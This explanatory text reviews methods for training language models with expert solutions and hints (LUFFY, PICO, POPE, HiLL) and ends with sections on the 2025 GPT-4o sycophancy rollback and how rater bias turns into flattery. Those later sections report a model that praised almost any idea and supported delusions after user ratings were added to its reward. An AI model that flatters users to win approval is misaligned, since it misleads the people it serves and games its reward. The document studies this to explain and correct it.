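The simplest way to use worked solutions is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict each token of an expert's solution from the text before it. This is behaviour cloning applied to text. Developers commonly do this before reinforcement learning.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, combined the two steps in a method called LUFFY. For each problem, LUFFY groups seven of the model's own attempts with one solution by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. If all seven attempts fail, the group's average reward is 0.125, so the expert's solution gets an advantage of 0.875 and the model learns mostly from that. If six of the seven succeed, the expert's solution gets an advantage of only 0.125. If all seven succeed, it gets 0, so the expert's style no longer influences the model, whereas in DQfD the human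 player's moves continue to influence the agent.

The basic version of this changed the model least where the expert wrote something the model found unlikely, which is often where the model has most to learn. Yan and colleagues therefore reweighted the updates. The table shows how strongly one expert token changes the model's score for that token, before multiplying by the advantage.

| Probability the model gives the expert's token | Fine-tuning | LUFFY without reweighting | LUFFY |
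|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.004 |

Without reweighting, LUFFY averaged 44.4 on six maths benchmarks, slightly below the 45.5 for reinforcement learning alone. Reweighting raised the average to 47.8, and removing a limit on the size of updates raised it to 50.1. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning averaged 48.2.

That last comparison turned out to be wrong. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two bugs in the software behind the fine-tuning results. The software processes each batch of examples in several pieces, and the more serious bug discarded every piece except the first. The other gave examples the wrong weights when the software averaged over pieces of different lengths. LUFFY ran on different software, so the more serious bug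 weakened only the methods LUFFY was compared with. The table shows averages on the same six benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training | Yan and colleagues | Limozin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 44.1 | 52.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 57.0 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 46.3 |

Limozin and colleagues ran LUFFY only once, but the corrected two-step method also beats the 50.1 that Yan and colleagues reported for it. On Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model with less mathematical training, the two-step method scored 43.7 on a smaller set of benchmarks, and the best of the published mixed methods scored 21.5. After fine-tuning, this model earned about 60% of the possible reward when reinforcement learning began, so few groups failed completely. The mixed methods started near zero and improved slowly.

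### The expert's surface habits

A model can copy an expert's style without learning the reasoning behind it. Yan and colleagues compared their trained models' solutions with DeepSeek-R1's using BLEU, which measures overlap in wording on a scale from 0 to 100. The fine-tuned model scored 57.5, LUFFY 44.8 and the model trained with reinforcement learning alone 8.8. The fine-tuned model also wrote longer solutions than LUFFY, averaging 4,646 tokens against 2,832, and its wrong solutions were often especially long. In one example, it kept restating the problem and starting sentences with "Wait" until its text broke down into repeated words.

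Yan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leads to rigid imitation. But they trained their fine-tuned model with the faulty software, so poor training may explain some of this behaviour. LUFFY itself still carries the risk. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* that LUFFY lowered the average maths score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 17.8 to 14.7. They suggest that DeepSeek-R1's solutions were too different from anything this small model would write.

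*When All Rollouts Fail* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) presents PICO, a method that tries to keep expert solutions closer to the student's own way of writing. The student first makes eight attempts alone. A second model, the teacher, helps write another only if all eight fail. Only the teacher can see an expert's solution. For each token, both models list their most likely candidates, and the student picks from the candidates that appear on both lists according to its own probabilities.

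For example, the student might give "expand" a probability of 60%, "factor" 20% and "substitute" 10%. If only "factor" and "substitute" are on the teacher's list, the student picks "factor" two times in three. Their combined probability was 30%, so the update for this choice has 0.3 times its usual weight. If the shared words have too little probability, PICO extends the teacher's list, and if that fails, the student chooses freely. The finished solution replaces one of the failed attempts only if its answer is correct.

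This rescued up to 80% of the groups in which every attempt had failed. Averaged over four maths benchmarks and two broader ones, PICO scored 32.0 with a 4-billion-parameter student, against 29.8 for LUFFY and 27.9 for GRPO alone. With an 8-billion-parameter student, the scores were 35.4, 33.6 and 31.8. When the teacher wrote the whole solution, the smaller student's average on the maths benchmarks fell from 37.2 to 33.8, close to the 32.7 of GRPO alone. This supports the idea that students learn best from solutions they could almost have written themselves. However, Wang and colleagues did not compare PICO with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, the simpler method that outperformed LUFFY, so it's unclear which of the two is better.

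### Hints that the model must learn to do without

A hint gives the model part of the solution and leaves it to find the rest. In POPE, Qu and colleagues collected problems that their model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening of a human-written solution that let the model succeed at least once. They then trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without these openings. They rewarded only correct answers and did not train the model to predict the human-written text.

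Like Salimans and Chen's saved positions in Montezuma's Revenge, POPE's hint changes the starting point but not the reward, so the best answer to the original problem stays the same. Salimans and Chen gradually moved the starting point back, whereas POPE keeps the hint fixed and relies on the unhinted half of training to teach the opening steps. If training included only hinted problems, the model could earn full reward without learning those steps.

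The skill partly carried over. POPE solved 10% more of the hard training problems, and the model's highest success rates on two recent competition benchmarks rose after training from 48% to 58% on a single attempt and from 77% to 83% within sixteen attempts. Some of that gain may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the hints.

Qu and colleagues also tested why the skill carries over. They suspected that the model often goes back over the hint while it reasons, and so practises the early steps as well as the later ones. In a second version, they told the model to continue from the hint without repeating or referring to it. This model solved more problems than the first when given hints, but fewer without them. Making the hinted problem easier can therefore reduce what the model learns about the original problem.

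### Measuring how much a solution depends on the hint

HiLL, the method of Xia and colleagues, trains a second language model to write better hints. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, this model sees one of the failed attempts and a correct solution, and writes four hints. The student makes eight attempts with each. A hint that leads to both successes and failures gives the student something to learn from, but it may do so by giving away the crucial step. HiLL therefore also measures hint reliance, which is how much more likely a correct solution is with the hint than without it:

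ρ = log P(solution with the hint) − log P(solution without the hint)

Xia and colleagues prove that if the student succeeds with probability p_h when it has the hint, its success rate without the hint is at least

p_h × exp(−ρ)

where ρ is the average over correct solutions. If the student succeeds half the time with a hint and ρ is 2, it must succeed at least 6.8% of the time without it. If ρ is 5, the guarantee falls to 0.3%.

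The hint-writing model receives a higher reward for hints with low reliance. In one geometry problem, its hint was to express an intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminate the parameter. The hint from a version trained without the reliance penalty set up the coordinates and equations. This longer hint led to success 38% of the time, against 13% for the shorter one, but left less for the student to work out. The table shows average maths scores without hints.

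| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 37.8 |
| GRPO alone | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| HiLL without the reliance penalty | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 44.2 |

The method improved on GRPO, but each training step took 3.8 times as long for the smaller model and 2.6 times as long for the larger one. Xia and colleagues compared the methods after the same number of steps, so GRPO might have narrowed the gap if given the same computing time.

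The theory also supports the method less than it seems to, because in practice HiLL divides ρ by the length of the solution. For a solution of 1,000 tokens with a total ρ of 5, this gives 0.005 per token, which lowers the hint's reward by less than 2%. Yet the guarantee for such a hint is almost useless. The evidence that the penalty works therefore comes from the difference in scores and the style of the hints, not from the proof.

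### What the answer check can overrule

The answer check protects these methods from many bad demonstrations and hints. Yan and colleagues removed expert solutions with wrong answers before training, but if one had remained, its reward would have been 0. If three of the model's seven attempts in the same group succeeded, the group's average reward would be 0.375 and the wrong solution's advantage would be −0.375, so the model would learn to avoid it. If all eight attempts made with a misleading hint fail, they are wasted, but the model learns nothing from the hint. Fine-tuning has no such protection while it runs, although reinforcement learning afterwards can correct some of what the model copied.

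But the check covers only the final answer, so an expert's poor reasoning can pass if it ends in the right number. In a test described in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026), researchers took short, correct solutions to hard problems, cut off the last tenth of the reasoning and had the model finish again. Only 74% of the new endings were correct, so some of the original successes were partly luck. Many wrong solutions also contained reasoning that could still have led to the right answer.

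### When users' ratings became part of the reward

Ratings can't be checked against an answer key. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with a combination of reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the updated model praised almost any idea a user had and even supported delusions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

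OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more detail. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It also thinks the users' ratings probably made this worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

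Suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on the main reward and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings count a quarter as much as the main reward, the candid answer has the higher total, 0.8 to 0.7. If they count three-quarters as much, the flattering answer wins, 1.1 to 1.0. Only the weight on the ratings has changed, and the ratings may still be useful for detecting answers that are simply bad.

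OpenAI's tests before the release mostly gave good results, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by which answers users preferred. A model that had learned to win approval would do well by those measures. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

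The company then added tests for flattery to its release process and said that behaviour problems could block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and focus more on long-term satisfaction when using feedback. Long-term satisfaction may reveal flattery that people come to regret, but it still measures what users like. The flattery tests are a more independent check because a model can do badly on them even if its users enjoy it.

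### How a mild bias becomes a strong habit

Even a mild bias among raters can make a language model flattering. Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equally good, raters pick the more flattering one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model fitted to these choices scores the more flattering answer higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Developers usually also penalize the language model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, with a strength β. The policy that best balances reward against this penalty multiplies the original odds of the more flattering answer by exp(0.41 / β).

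If the model originally flattered one time in ten and β is 0.1, the odds rise from 1:9 to about 58:9, and the model flatters 86% of the time. With β at 1, it flatters only 14% of the time. The strength of a habit in the trained model therefore depends on how hard the developer optimizes as well as on the size of the raters' bias. This calculation assumes that training reaches the best policy, and real answers differ in many ways besides flattery.

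The theorem about potentials may offer a way to add another signal without changing the goal. Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, try this with a method that trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They use a larger teacher model to estimate how promising each partial answer is, and use the differences between these estimates as a shaping reward. They point out that adding the teacher's token probabilities to the reward could change which policy is best. They report that their version improved small models on several benchmarks.

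However, the theorem can't explain that improvement. Both answers in a pair start from the same prompt and the intermediate potentials cancel, so their total extra rewards differ only in the potentials of the finished answers. If those were 0, as the theorem requires, the extra reward would cancel and have no effect on training. Any contribution from the teacher must therefore come from the final potentials, which can change which answer is best.

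### Correcting a biased labeller with a few trusted answers

Developers often save money by having a language model label answers in place of people. These models tend to favour long and flattering answers, according to earlier studies cited in *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Frankel and colleagues measure this bias by having people label a small sample of the same examples.

Suppose a model labeller picks the more flattering answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. People also judge 100 of these pairs, chosen at random. On those 100, the labeller picks the flattering answer 72% of the time and people pick it 55% of the time. The labeller's bias is therefore about 17 percentage points, and subtracting it from 70% gives a corrected figure of 53%. But with only 100 pairs, the estimate of 17 could easily be off by 5 points, and more labels from the model wouldn't make it more precise.

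Earlier methods always apply the full correction, which removes the bias on average but can add a lot of noise. ABC-Align applies only a fraction of it. In simplified form, the best fraction is

bias² / (bias² + noise²)

With a bias of 17 points and noise of 5, the method applies 92% of the correction, but with a bias of 2 points and the same noise, it applies only 14% and relies mostly on the cheap labels. In practice it corrects the updates to the model rather than a percentage, and it estimates the bias and noise during training because nobody knows the true bias beforehand. Frankel and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier methods of this kind when trusted labels were scarce, both in training reward models and in training language models of up to 3 billion parameters.

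The correction depends on the quality of the trusted labels. If the people who judge the 100 pairs like flattery as much as the labeller does, the measured bias is 0 and the method leaves the labels unchanged. For the same reason, more ratings from ordinary users would not have helped in OpenAI's case. Its expert testers' doubts were closer to the trusted judgement that such a correction needs, but the company gave them less weight than the ratings.
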